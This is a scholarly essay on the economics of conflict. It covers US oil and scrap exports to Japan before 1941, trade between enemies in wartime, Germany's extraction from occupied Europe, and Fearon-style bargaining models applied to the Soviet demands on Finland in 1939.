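Liberman wrote that the growing conflict had little effect on trade between the United States and Japan until 1941. Kim's totals support this. American exports to Japan were worth $232 million in 1939, $227 million in 1940 and only $60 million in 1941. But the mix of goods Japan bought changed greatly. Scrap exports fell by almost half in 1940, from $32.5 million to $17.0 million, and stopped in 1941. Japan obtained 17 per cent fewer barrels of American petroleum in 1940 than in 1939, but the combined value of its crude oil, gasoline and lubricating oil rose by 29 per cent because it was buying less crude and more refined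 fuel.

Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, rejects Liberman's account more completely and traces American policy to the First World War. In November 1918, when Japan had more than 72,000 troops in Siberia instead of the agreed 12,000, President Woodrow Wilson suspended licences to export cotton to Japan and import silk from it. Within weeks Japan had withdrawn 14,000 troops and promised to withdraw another 34,000. The United States also ended loans to Japan in January 1932 and managed trade with it from 1933.

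Lehmann argues that even Japan's dependence on American oil was deliberate. The United States became Japan's largest supplier by the late 1920s partly to keep Japan from renewing its alliance with Britain, which had ensured Japan's supply from the Dutch East Indies. Those oilfields were nearly 1,500 miles closer to Japan than American ones, and a 1928 international cartel agreement called for supply from the nearest source, so commercial interest alone should have led the companies to sell Japan less American oil. This is good evidence that politics affected the trade, but weaker evidence of a consistent plan lasting until 1941.

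Lehmann also distinguishes trade that makes a rival more dependent from trade that makes it more independent, such as the transfer of synthetic-fuel technology. The order of the American restrictions on Japan fits this distinction well. Japan lacked the technology and skilled staff to refine high-grade gasoline. In December 1939, Washington asked companies to withhold that technology, a year and a half before it stopped selling crude oil.

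Kim's account fits the American case better than the other main account. It explains why the United States could do to Japan what Britain had not done to Germany, and American officials compared losses as the theory describes. In the spring of 1941, the Export Control Administration advised that the United States could ban Japanese imports without serious economic harm.

Kim's account is weaker on timing. Japan had few other suppliers from the autumn of 1939, yet American oil kept flowing until the summer of 1941. Kim also treats the presence of other partners as largely outside the leading power's control, but Washington and London helped cut Japan off from them. American agencies bought up raw materials that Japan might have used, the State Department discussed making Latin American loans conditional on refusing sales to Japan, and British officials proposed controlling the world's tankers.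 The lack of partners made an embargo possible, but that lack resulted partly from the decision to restrict trade.

Liberman's warning that economic conflict can worsen a threat is one explanation for the delay over oil, and it fits the outcome. Theories of preventive war usually predict that a leading country will attack a rising one because of a commitment problem, in which the rising country cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. In 1941, however, the weaker country struck first. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) explain this with a model in which a country that depends on strategic imports may start a war if it fears a blockade.

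Japan could not have lasted long without imported oil. It bought 24.9 million barrels from the United States in 1940. If that was about 80 per cent of its needs, it was using some 31 million barrels a year, and its April 1941 stockpile of 48.9 million would have lasted around nineteen months without imports, or less in a major war. The United States was also building a navy that would be clearly superior in the Pacific, so every month of waiting would have left Japan with less oil and a stronger opponent. Kim sets out to explain the leading power's strategy rather than its results, and this case shows why a larger economic loss for the challenger does not necessarily make the leading power safer.

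### What governments allow during a war

Grinberg (2021) shows in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* that many governments that fear a rival's gains keep trading with it even during war. When Britain entered the First World War, it had banned only 20 per cent of the goods that it would eventually keep from the enemy. About half of the goods it eventually banned were still legal to export at the end of August 1915, and Britain continued some trade until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice. Grinberg counts British goods that reached the enemy through neutral countries, but not smuggled ones.

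Governments make these decisions product by product, according to Grinberg. They consider the enemy's conversion time for each product and the revenue their own country would lose by giving up the trade. Grinberg's book *Trade in War* sets out the possible combinations:

| | Enemy can convert the gain quickly | Enemy needs a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss of revenue | Trade | Trade |
| Small loss of revenue | Ban | Trade |

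A government bans trade with the enemy in a product only if the enemy can quickly convert it to military use and the lost revenue would be small. If the loss would be large, the government keeps trading to protect the country's long-term security. If conversion is slow, the enemy will not benefit in time to affect the fighting.

"Quickly" here means within the expected length of the war, since governments can't know the actual length. Little that Germany bought in October 1918 could have helped it before the armistice, but few people knew then how close the end was. Something that takes a year to strengthen an army is harmless in a six-month war but dangerous in a three-year one, so governments ban more goods as a war drags on. They also accept larger economic losses when their survival is at stake.

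During the First World War, British merchants received licences to import German aniline dyes, which come from coal tar. Britain also allowed exports of hemp, flax and tallow to Germany for the first six months of the war. The dyes could not strengthen the German army once they had left Germany, although the payments for them could. British textile makers had bought nearly all their synthetic dyes from Germany and would have suffered badly without them. Britain imported German dyes again during the Second World War for the same reason.

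Coal is harder for Grinberg's theory to explain. It still powered warships in 1914, so its conversion time was short, yet Britain allowed trade with the enemy in coal for the first year of the war. The theory can explain this only if the lost revenue would have been large, which is possible, since coal was one of Britain's main exports to Germany. But because either slow conversion or a large loss is enough to justify trade, it is easy to find a reason after the fact for trade in almost any product. Bans are a stronger test, because they require both quick conversion and a small loss.

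Neutral countries' rights matter for the same reason as Kim's alternative partners. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 protected much neutral shipping in wartime. If a country at war stopped selling to its enemy, neutral merchants could often take over the business, so the country lost income while its enemy lost little. Without such rights, a naval power could cut the enemy off from the whole world and share the cost with every other trading country.

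Trade statistics are less reliable evidence than these legal rules. Barbieri and Levy (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, studied seven pairs of countries since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade. A test on such a small sample could miss a substantial fall. Grinberg notes in *Trade in War* that recorded trade between enemies usually drops to very little, but that these records omit goods that pass through neutral countries, and that researchers often enter missing wartime figures as zero.

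Wartime trade also weakens the idea that commerce prevents war. Two countries that expect to keep trading while they fight have less to lose by going to war, so trade gives them less reason to stay at peace. Grinberg argues that this applies most to countries that depend heavily on each other, because they would lose the most from a complete break. In the model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, war ends all trade, so the model would overstate what some countries lose by fighting.

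Grinberg's theory covers only countries that traded before the war. They had already decided that the benefits were worth the risk, so their behaviour is weak evidence about deals that governments refused in peacetime for fear of relative gains.

### Gains that arrive in time

A rival's gain is a military danger only if the rival can use it before the contest is over, so how much a government should worry about reinvestment depends on how long the contest will last. Suppose an enemy gains 1 and can either spend it on shells, which it can fire almost immediately, or build a factory that produces 0.1 worth of shells a year. The factory will have produced 0.4 by the end of a four-year war and 2.0 after twenty years, so it is the more dangerous use of the money only if the rivalry lasts longer than ten years. Chamberlain's supporters worried about the growth of German industry over decades, whereas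 British officials in 1914 had to think about the next few months.

By this reasoning, oil should have been one of the first products the United States refused to sell to Japan. A warship can burn fuel as soon as it arrives, and American producers had plenty of other customers. But the two countries were still at peace, and the sales did little to prepare Japan for a later war with the United States because Japan used the oil about as fast as it bought it. Its stockpile fell from 51.4 million barrels in April 1939 to 48.9 million two years later. Much of the immediate military harm from the sales was to China, which Japan was already fighting.

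## German exploitation of occupied Europe, 1940 to 1944

A state that conquers a rival may be able to use the rival's whole economy for the expense of occupying it, whereas trade would give it only the output it paid for. Captured factories can then arm the conqueror for its next conquest. Between March 1939 and June 1940, Germany took over Bohemia and Moravia, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France. It drew on their economies until 1944 or later, so the occupation is a good test of whether conquered industry helps a conqueror make further conquests.

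### Utility, cost and the transfer discount

Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, borrowed the idea of cumulativity from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who used it to describe inequality within countries. Where voters cast open ballots, a landlord can threaten to evict tenants who vote the wrong way. Land then brings political power, which the landlord can use to keep the land or add to it. A secret ballot weakens the link between land and political power, so less depends on who owns the land.

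Van Evera measures a resource's cumulativity by how much it helps a state acquire or protect other resources, minus the cost of extracting it. That cost includes policing and governing the territory, and a conqueror would need fewer police to extract Kuwait's oil than Vietnam's agricultural surplus. The result can be positive, zero or negative, and a province that costs more to hold than it yields weakens the state that holds it.

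Most resources are worth less to a conqueror than to their original owner. Van Evera calls this difference the transfer discount. It is large when the population is willing and able to resist, when the conqueror's methods of control are poor, and when production depends on local cooperation. Occasionally a resource is worth more to the conqueror. Pakistan, for example, could probably govern Kashmir more cheaply than India can, because most people there are Muslim.

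The calculation can be written with u for the strength that a resource gives its owner, d for the transfer discount and c for the cost of extraction:

cumulativity for a conqueror = u × (1 − d) − c

Van Evera's discount includes some of the losses from resistance. To avoid counting them twice, d here covers only lost output, and c covers all policing and administration. Suppose an industrial region gives its owner 50 units of military strength a year, but only 40 under occupation. If holding the region takes 7 units a year, the conqueror gains 33. If it takes 40, the conqueror gains nothing, and if it takes 55, the conqueror loses 15. Even then, the former owner has lost 50, so the conquest is an absolute loss for the conqueror but a gain of 35 relative to that enemy.

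Cumulativity also depends on how easy conquest is. If defenders have the advantage, a state with more factories can't use them to seize much, so states with fewer have little to fear. If attackers have the advantage, a small lead in resources may be enough to take a neighbour's. Technology also changes the value of particular resources. Timber for masts mattered in the age of sail and coaling stations in the age of steam, while uranium ore had little military value before the atomic bomb.

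Van Evera argues that high cumulativity makes every dispute more worth fighting over, because the winner of one has an advantage in the next. Suppose two equal states are quarrelling over a border province worth 1 and will later quarrel over a region worth 10. The province is worth only 1 to each state if it has no effect on the later contest, but 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 if holding it raises a state's chance of winning the region from 40 to 60 per cent. In the second case, both states will accept three times the losses to get it.

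Governments may destroy what they cannot hold, as Allied bombers did to German and Japanese industry and retreating armies did to their own countryside. Fear of losing cumulative resources also helped cause the war. German and Japanese leaders believed that an enemy blockade could cut off their food and energy unless they controlled their own supplies. Hitler said in August 1939 that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again. American leaders opposed both countries partly because they feared what the Axis could do with the industry of Western Europe and East Asia.

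### How Germany made the occupied countries pay

German forces usually began by looting military equipment, supplies and valuables. Combat vehicles taken from Czechoslovakia equipped three of the ten panzer divisions that led the attack on France in 1940.

Looting could not keep factories running, so Germany obtained a continuing supply of goods by buying them, as Scherner and White describe in *Paying for Hitler's War*. In each occupied country, the central bank opened a special account for the German forces and filled it with newly created local currency. German officials used the money to buy what they wanted, so a French manufacturer was paid in ordinary francs, as in any other sale. In some countries these purchases reached a quarter of GDP or more.

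Germany also used the clearing agreements it had developed after effectively leaving the gold standard in 1931. When a Belgian firm exported machinery to Germany, the buyer paid Reichsmarks into a blocked account, and the Belgian central bank paid the exporter in Belgian francs. Belgium could not freely spend the Reichsmarks, so each shipment in effect added to a loan from Belgium to Germany.

The governments of the occupied countries could pay for all this by raising taxes, selling bonds or creating money. Many avoided higher taxes because people were already poor, and tried to contain inflation with wage and price controls.

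Germany at first charged France 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than German officials could spend. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, the charge fell to 300 million in 1941 and rose to 500 million by 1943. Until the Allies threatened to invade, fewer than 40,000 German officers, most of them too old or unfit for the front, administered the whole country. Germany needed so few presumably because French officials, police and managers did most of the administrative work.

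*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a growth model to estimate that the payments were equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years, before counting the effects of forced labour and of wage and price controls. Much of the burden therefore fell after the Germans had left. A conqueror that intended to stay would also have faced the debt and the suppressed inflation.

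Germany also brought in more than seven million foreign workers. Scherner and White quote an estimate by the historians Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov that the foreign workforce was worth about 10 per cent of German war spending.

### How much Germany extracted

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, estimated how much Germany gained from its main conquests in western and central Europe. The rates run from each country's surrender to March 1944. They give the value of what Germany extracted, minus the cost of occupation, as a share of the country's prewar gross national product (GNP). The book also has figures for how much of their own prewar GNP the major powers mobilised for war:

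| Economy | Average share of prewar GNP | Compared with Germany's rate at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–43 | 67% | 1.29 |
| Germany, 1940–43 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Britain, 1940–43 | 50% | 0.96 |
| Netherlands and Belgium, under occupation | 44% | 0.85 |
| Average of the six conquered economies | 33% | 0.63 |
| Denmark, under occupation | 19% | 0.37 |

The average transfer discount was about 37 per cent, if Germany's own effort shows what a determined government can get from an industrial economy. It was 15 per cent in the Netherlands and Belgium and 63 per cent in Denmark. Van Evera takes these figures as proof that conquering industrial areas could sharply change the balance of power, at least in the 1940s.

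A share of prewar GNP depends on how much an economy grew or shrank during the war, as well as on how much of its output its rulers took. American output grew rapidly, so 67 per cent of prewar GNP was a smaller share of output in 1943. If Belgian output had fallen by a fifth under occupation, 44 per cent of prewar GNP would have been 55 per cent of current output. Liberman's measure is still the right one for a conqueror's gains, because a large share of an economy the conqueror has ruined should not count as a large gain.

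Denmark's 63 per cent discount is a poor guide to how well a population can resist. Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. They attribute such differences between advanced economies to political factors, so Germany may have chosen to take less from Denmark. The discount also rests on the assumption that the original owner would have fought a total war. Denmark surrendered within hours of the invasion, and its government seems very unlikely ever to have devoted half of GNP to arms.

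Official statistics also omit whatever people hid from the occupiers. In the Netherlands, clandestine production amounted to 20 to 25 per cent of farm output. It made life more bearable than the official rations suggest and limited German control, although Scherner and White think it did little to hinder the occupiers.

Later research tends to support Liberman on the scale of extraction. Funds from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs, and countries under German occupation or influence paid for or produced a similar share of its munitions and materials. Earlier historians underestimated the scale of extraction partly because Germany spent much of the money inside the occupied countries, so it barely affected the official German trade balance.

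These gains helped Germany pursue others. Czech equipment helped it defeat France, and a considerable share of the French occupation payments went to the war against the Soviet Union. German power would have grown with increasing returns if each victory had kept making the next one easier, but the invasion of the Soviet Union failed, and Germany was soon at war with a coalition that had far greater resources. Most of the arms Germany bought with foreign money were used up in the fighting, whereas a shipyard earns money every year.

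Liberman does not count such setbacks. His calculation leaves out the cost of the war itself, sanctions by other countries, the value of strategic territory and the benefit of removing a hostile neighbour. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* called the book clever but unconvincing, and pointed to the reactions empires provoke. Japan's expansion led to war with the United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race. These examples don't refute Liberman's figures, which measure only what a conqueror can extract from territory it already holds. But they show that a policy of conquest can be disastrous even when the rate of extraction is high.

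### Ruthlessness and the choice of cases

Liberman argues that a ruthless conqueror can profit from occupying a modern country. Many scholars had assumed that nationalism made such occupations unprofitable, because workers would strike or go slow, partisans would blow up railways, and the occupier would spend more on repression than it could extract. Liberman calls this the quagmire view. He examined five cases: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, Nazi rule in Western Europe, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He found that conquest did not pay well in wartime Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he attributes both failures to a lack of ruthlessness.

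Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that resistance is not inevitable but objects to the choice of cases. An occupier can try to extract resources only from territory it has conquered. Populations that resist fiercely are more likely to defeat an invader, so they tend not to appear in the sample. France fell in six weeks and proved fairly easy to exploit, but Britain would probably have been much harder if Germany had conquered it. The 33 per cent average is therefore an estimate for countries that Germany could defeat, and Hitler would have been wrong to expect as much from those he had not yet beaten.

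Brooks also thinks that the Soviet case, the only one after 1945, counts against Liberman. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war. But a RAND study estimated that the Soviet empire's costs reached 3 per cent of Soviet GNP in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that spending, or about 1.9 per cent of GNP. In 1988 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was shocked by a report that put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year.

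Liberman replies that these allies spent more on their own armed forces than they received in subsidies, so the Soviet Union still gained militarily. The value of that gain depends on whether Polish, Czechoslovak and Hungarian soldiers would have fought for Moscow. Brooks has good reason to doubt that they would have, given the Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and martial law in Poland. The Soviet record suggests that a conqueror can suppress unrest for decades and still lose money.

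### Why conquest may now bring less

In the 1990s, Van Evera identified seven developments that had made many resources less cumulative. Nuclear weapons probably matter most. A country that can destroy an attacker several times over gains little from another steelworks and is not much less secure if it loses a border province. Missiles also reduce the value of buffer territory and distant bases.

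Industrial economies have also become more flexible, and governments better at redirecting them in an emergency. These economies can find substitutes when foreign supplies stop, so they have less need for an empire to protect them from blockade. Van Evera notes that every international raw materials cartel had failed except OPEC, the oil producers' group, which had limited success.

Holding conquered territory has become harder. Nationalism spread with literacy and gives conquered people a reason to resist, and the spread of small arms and land mines has made resistance easier. Human rights norms also restrain many governments from using the kind of repression that Hitler used. Captured manpower has become less useful too. Ancient fleets could use slaves as rowers, but armoured warfare requires soldiers who show initiative, and conscripts who want their conqueror to lose won't show it.

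Faster communications allow an aggressor's targets to form a coalition against it. Rome's victims could not coordinate well enough to do this. Finally, Van Evera thinks wealthy economies are much harder to exploit by force now that they depend on knowledge.

Van Evera also identifies two trends in the opposite direction. Industrial societies have become more urban, and occupiers find cities easier to police than countryside. Nuclear weapons have also made a reputation for carrying out threats more valuable, since disputes between nuclear powers depend more on each side's perceived will to fight than on the number of its tanks. This second trend could be dangerous if governments fight wars to protect their reputations, but he cites research suggesting that such wars gain them little credibility, because other governments give little weight to a country's past behaviour when judging its threats.

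Several of the seven developments limit particular kinds of conquest. Nuclear weapons protect the countries that have them and any allies they can credibly defend, but many countries have neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally. Human rights norms restrain only governments that accept them, and Liberman's argument is about governments that don't. Land mines and rifles suit rural guerrillas better than urban office workers, as Van Evera's own point about urbanisation implies.

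### Running a knowledge economy by force

Van Evera argues that a conqueror would have to wreck a modern economy to control it. The conqueror would restrict computers, photocopiers, scientific journals and foreign travel to prevent organised resistance. A steel mill can operate under these restrictions, but a software company or a research laboratory can't. The Soviet Union imposed similar restrictions on its own people and fell further behind the West, which helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to begin his reforms.

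Liberman replies that information technology also helps the police. Governments can use cameras, miniature microphones and computerised records to find dissidents, and better transport to reach them. In one respect, modern workers are also easier to coerce than farmers, who can feed themselves when they refuse to cooperate. People in cities need wages, so an occupier can tell them to work or starve.

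Brooks finds this reply persuasive but argues that conquest would still be less profitable even if nobody resisted. Some of the most skilled people would flee, although a fast invader could close the borders. The conqueror could ship machines home, as earlier conquerors did, but many would be of little use without trained operators. Investors would be slow to fund risky ideas if the ruler could confiscate the proceeds. An occupier would have to supervise its new subjects closely. A foreman can see whether a labourer is shovelling coal, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking. Close supervision also tends to reduce the innovation on which such an economy depends.

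Brooks argues that globalised production further reduces the gains from conquest. A country that once made whole cars may now make only the transmissions, while other countries make the engines and body panels. An invader would capture only one part of the supply chain and have to buy or build the rest. Foreign customers would also look for other suppliers, because they could not rely on a factory that might be bombed or put under sanctions.

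Technology is often split between countries. Brooks cites a study which found that firms in information technology and biotechnology formed an average of 6.5 new alliances with each other a year in the early 1970s, and 271 a year in 1984–87. An invader might therefore get only part of a technology, and might bomb a laboratory that its own companies depend on.

Companies can also buy much of what armies used to seize. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American companies. Brooks wrote in 1999 that the United States could easily conquer Canada but had no reason to.

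Brooks presents these as deductive arguments, none of them individually decisive, and acknowledges that there are too few cases for a strong test. No one has occupied a highly advanced economy since these changes took place. The arguments are also stronger for a long occupation than a short one. Poor investment and slow innovation could ruin a conquered economy over twenty years, but a conqueror that wants shells for a two-year war may care only about the existing factories. Germany's extraction from occupied Europe lasted about four years. The dispersal of production is a more immediate problem for a conqueror, since a factory that makes transmissions is of limited use without a supply of engines.

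For these reasons, Van Evera is probably right that a conqueror would now get proportionately less from a rich economy than Germany got from Belgium, even if Liberman is right that the population could be coerced. This matters less to a government that mainly wants to weaken a rival, because the rival loses the captured industry even if occupation ruins it and the transfer discount is close to 100 per cent.

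### Falling dominoes

Van Evera concludes that mid-century leaders who thought industrial regions highly cumulative were correct, as Germany's gains from its empire show. American leaders applied similar reasoning to much poorer countries during the Cold War. According to the domino theory, if communists took one country in the Third World, they could use it to take the next. President Eisenhower cited Indochina's tin and tungsten as reasons to defend it, and in 1954 Newsweek described the region's raw materials as "essential to Western industrial civilization".

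Arguments of this kind often relied on several steps. American planners feared that the Soviet Union could use bases in the Caribbean to stop reinforcements from reaching Europe, that it could then seize Western Europe, and that this would help it expand in North America. Suppose an official gives each step an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Doubling the probability of all three steps leads the official to put the chance of the final disaster at 51 per cent, eight times the true figure of about 6 per cent.

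Some American officials were sceptical at the time. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, agreed with the historian Edward Gibbon that holding distant provinces in obedience was contrary to nature. In effect, he thought the transfer discount was large. But in 1950 NSC 68, a government paper on Cold War strategy, warned that any substantial further Soviet expansion might make it impossible to assemble a coalition strong enough to resist. On that view, almost every country was essential to the defence of every other.

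Communists won in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not follow, and Western industry managed without Indochina's minerals. Van Evera finds good evidence that Americans had overstated the cumulativity of Third World resources. He judges that governments have overstated cumulativity more often than not, causing a fair amount of avoidable conflict. He acknowledges that scholars had studied the question very little, so this general judgement is less secure than his verdict on the domino theory.

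Van Evera writes in a note that people who think relative gains dominate foreign policy must believe that gains are cumulative, because states fear a rival's relative gains only when resources are cumulative. This is almost true by definition, since any gain that improves a state's chances in a single war counts as cumulative, even if it never grows. A government that overestimates how useful a rival's gains will be is likely to refuse deals that would leave it better off and no less safe.

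## Soviet demands on Finland in 1939

In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for 2,761 square kilometres of land and offered 5,529 in exchange. The Finnish government refused because it feared that giving up this land would make the next demand harder to resist, and the Red Army invaded seven weeks later. Such territory is a cumulative resource, as Belgian factories were for Germany. The political scientist James Fearon used the case to help explain how two governments can end up in a war that both would rather avoid.

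### What Moscow asked for

In September and October 1939, the Soviet Union pressed the Baltic states into defence pacts that gave it military bases there. On 5 October it asked Finland to send a delegate too. *The Development of Finnish-Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (1940) reproduces the proposals from both sides. Finland's foreign ministry published it during the war to win support abroad.

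Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that they wanted to protect Leningrad, a city of 3.5 million people. The Finnish frontier was 32 kilometres away, within range of heavy guns. They first proposed a mutual assistance pact, but dropped it because Finland was neutral. These were their main demands on 14 October and the most that Finland offered in reply:

| Soviet demand | Finland's furthest offer |
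|---|---|
| Five islands or island groups in the Gulf of Finland | Most of them, including the southern part of Suursaari |
| A frontier much further from Leningrad on the Karelian Isthmus | A smaller strip of the isthmus |
| A 30-year lease of the port of Hanko, with up to 5,000 troops | Nothing |
| The western part of a peninsula on the Arctic coast | Part of that area |
| No fortifications on either side of the isthmus frontier | Nothing |

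The Soviet Union later dropped the demand about fortifications. It also cut the proposed garrison at Hanko to 4,000 troops and promised to withdraw it when the war between Germany and the Western powers ended. When Finland objected to a foreign base on its territory, the Soviet Union offered to buy the land instead.

Finland replied that Soviet troops at Hanko could be used to attack it. The new frontier on the isthmus would have come too close to Viipuri, its largest export harbour. According to the Finnish foreign minister, some 60,000 Finns lived in the area Moscow wanted. The land offered in exchange had no military value. The Soviet Union had also promised in 1932 to respect the existing frontier, and had since extended that promise to 1945. The foreign minister asked what guarantee there was that Moscow would respect new treaties if it did not keep its old ones.

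The talks broke down on 13 November, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland held out for 105 days and lost nearly 26,000 dead or missing, while the Soviet side lost well over 120,000. Under the peace treaty of March 1940, Finland gave up the whole isthmus, including Viipuri, along with the islands and other border districts, and leased Hanko to the Soviet Union for thirty years.

### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want one

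Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. He finds two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to settle. They may hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms, which makes it hard for either to believe the other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side would grow stronger under the settlement and cannot bind itself to keep it. This problem can cause war even if the two governments understand each other perfectly.

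Finland offered most of the islands the Soviet Union demanded, and the talks failed over Hanko and the Karelian Isthmus. Fearon's account mentions only the refusal to cede "some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland". The correction helps the argument, because a naval base at Hanko and a frontier close to Viipuri would have mattered more in a later war than the islands.

The problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100 in each period, and the weaker one holds all of it. Its rival will attack unless it hands over a strip worth 5. War now is worth an average of 40 a period to the weaker state, after allowing for the risk of defeat and the cost of fighting. If it gives up the strip, it keeps 95 this period, but its rival will then demand as much as it can get without a fight. From the next period onwards, the weaker state can therefore expect no more than war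 would be worth to it by then. With a discount factor of δ, the average value of conceding is

(1 − δ) × land kept this period + δ × later value of war

If the strip contains the weaker state's main defences, losing it might cut that state's later value of war to 20. At a discount factor of 0.9, conceding is then worth 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 20 = 27.5, so the weaker state fights. If the later value falls only to 35, conceding is worth 9.5 + 31.5 = 41, and it yields. Fighting and conceding are worth the same when the later value is about 33.9.

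The weaker state's refusal may leave the rival no better off. If war would bring the rival 50, both states would prefer to war a lasting division that gave the weaker state 45 and the rival 55. But gaining 55 would also make the rival stronger, and nothing would then stop it from asking for more.

Patience makes agreement harder here. A state with a discount factor below about 0.73 would give up the strip even if the later value of war fell to 20, because it would care more about the 95 it could keep for now.

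### Small concessions and sudden shifts

The example suggests that large, sudden shifts in strength prevent agreement, but small ones do not. Fearon (1996) reaches a similar but more precise result in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each period of the model, one state proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period. War never occurs if the states can divide the land as finely as they like, neither enjoys risk for its own sake, and the chance of winning changes smoothly with the amount of land.

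Peace of this kind can still be disastrous for the state that receives the demands. Suppose each state starts with 50 of 100 units of land, its chance of winning a war equals its share, and fighting lowers the threatened state's payoff by 100 once, equivalent to 10 a period at a discount factor of 0.9. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to that state. Its rival can demand 1 unit of land, because keeping 49 now and expecting 39 later is also worth 4.9 + 35.1 = 40. If the rival demands another unit each period, the threatened state has nothing left after fifty periods, although no single demand was worth a war.

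If land did not affect strength, the rival could take 10 units at once and would then have to stop. Knowing that each loss will weaken it makes the threatened state give up less at a time, but it may lose more in the end. The outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of war:

| Change in the chance of winning per unit of land | First concession | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 1.8 units | Concessions shrink, and the state keeps about 30 |
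| 1 percentage point | 1.0 unit | The state loses everything in 50 periods |
| 2 percentage points | 0.5 units | Concessions grow, and the state loses everything in 26 periods |

These figures come from Fearon's formulas, under the assumption that only the rival makes proposals. In the middle case, another way of bargaining could produce a quite different result.

War becomes possible in Fearon's model when the smallest available concession causes a jump in military strength and one of the two states prefers war to living with the existing division for ever. Such a jump can occur at a river, where a state may be safe while it holds its own bank but almost defenceless once the enemy has crossed. A threatened state can therefore lose everything peacefully through small concessions, yet may fight over a single hill, so the total amount it stands to lose is a poor guide to whether it will fight.

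The isthmus talks at first resembled a series of small concessions. Finland initially planned to discuss only some islands, then offered a small part of the isthmus, and then a larger one. It refused to go further when the proposed frontier threatened Viipuri. Hanko was harder to divide because even a small garrison there would have given the Soviet Union a foothold behind Finland's defences.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that even a jump in strength may not be enough to cause war. The example with the strip of land assumed that the rival would later take everything it could. Suppose instead that the rival can leave the weaker state some of what peace saves, and that war would permanently destroy a fifth of a stake worth 100. A state with an even chance of winning gets 40 from war, as before. If a concession cuts its chance to 25 per cent, war is worth 20 to it and 60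 to its rival. Peace preserves the full 100, so the rival could leave it 40 and still keep 60. If the weaker state could count on that 40, conceding would be worth 45.5, more than the 40 from fighting now, and it would concede.

In Powell's account, war is certain only when the shift in power is larger than what the states save by avoiding war. For war to be certain between very patient states, the chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Few rivers or mountain passes would make that much difference, although a line of fortifications might.

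All these calculations hold the economic stake at 100. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that Fearon's model lets land affect military strength but does not explain how the economic stakes change. The model is therefore better suited to gains that help a state win more land than to gains that make a whole economy grow.

### When power shifts without a concession

A rival may also grow stronger through industry or population, whatever the two sides agree. Fearon's 1995 article covers this case too. Let p₁ be the rival's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period onwards, and c the declining state's cost of war as a multiple of one period's stake. The declining state attacks if

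δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9 and c at 1, the declining state will fight if its rival's chance of winning is set to rise from 50 per cent to anything above about 57 per cent, even if the rival offers it the entire stake for one period. It fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it does not expect an attack later.

Van Evera calls such temporary advantages and dangers "windows" of opportunity and vulnerability. He expects declining states to attack early, or to rush negotiations and make mistakes. They may also give up on diplomacy because they doubt a rising state will keep today's agreements once it is stronger. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably stemmed from windows, real or imagined. He thinks real windows are rare and that governments often exaggerate them.

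In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break that promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

War can also change the balance without removing the loser. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, distinguish a side's military power, which determines its chance of winning, from its political power, which determines its share of resources in peacetime. They find that the main cause of war is a mismatch between the two. In the last period of their model, a side with 70 per cent of the military power but 50 per cent of the political power attacks whenever war costs less than 20 per cent of the resources.

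A first war can reduce or increase that mismatch. Suppose each kind of power shifts towards the winner by half the smaller side's share. If the militarily stronger side wins, it has 85 per cent of the military power and 75 per cent of the political power, and the mismatch falls to 10 points. If it loses, the figures are 55 and 25, and the mismatch grows to 30. The peace of March 1940 lasted only fifteen months. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Finland joined the war and tried to recover what it had lost.

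### Ways to make an agreement last

Dividing a large concession into smaller ones can prevent a war if the rivals' relative strength then changes gradually. This does little for a state that would still lose everything over time, so a lasting settlement also needs some reason for the demands to stop.

An outside power could guarantee an agreement by promising to punish whichever side breaks it. The Soviet-Finnish peace treaty of 1920 called for an international guarantee of the neutrality of Suursaari, but none followed. In the summer of 1939, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed guaranteeing Finland, Finland objected because a vague guarantee might have threatened its independence. By October, Britain and France were at war with Germany. After the Soviet Union invaded Finland, the League of Nations expelled it and asked League members to help Finland, but the invasion continued.

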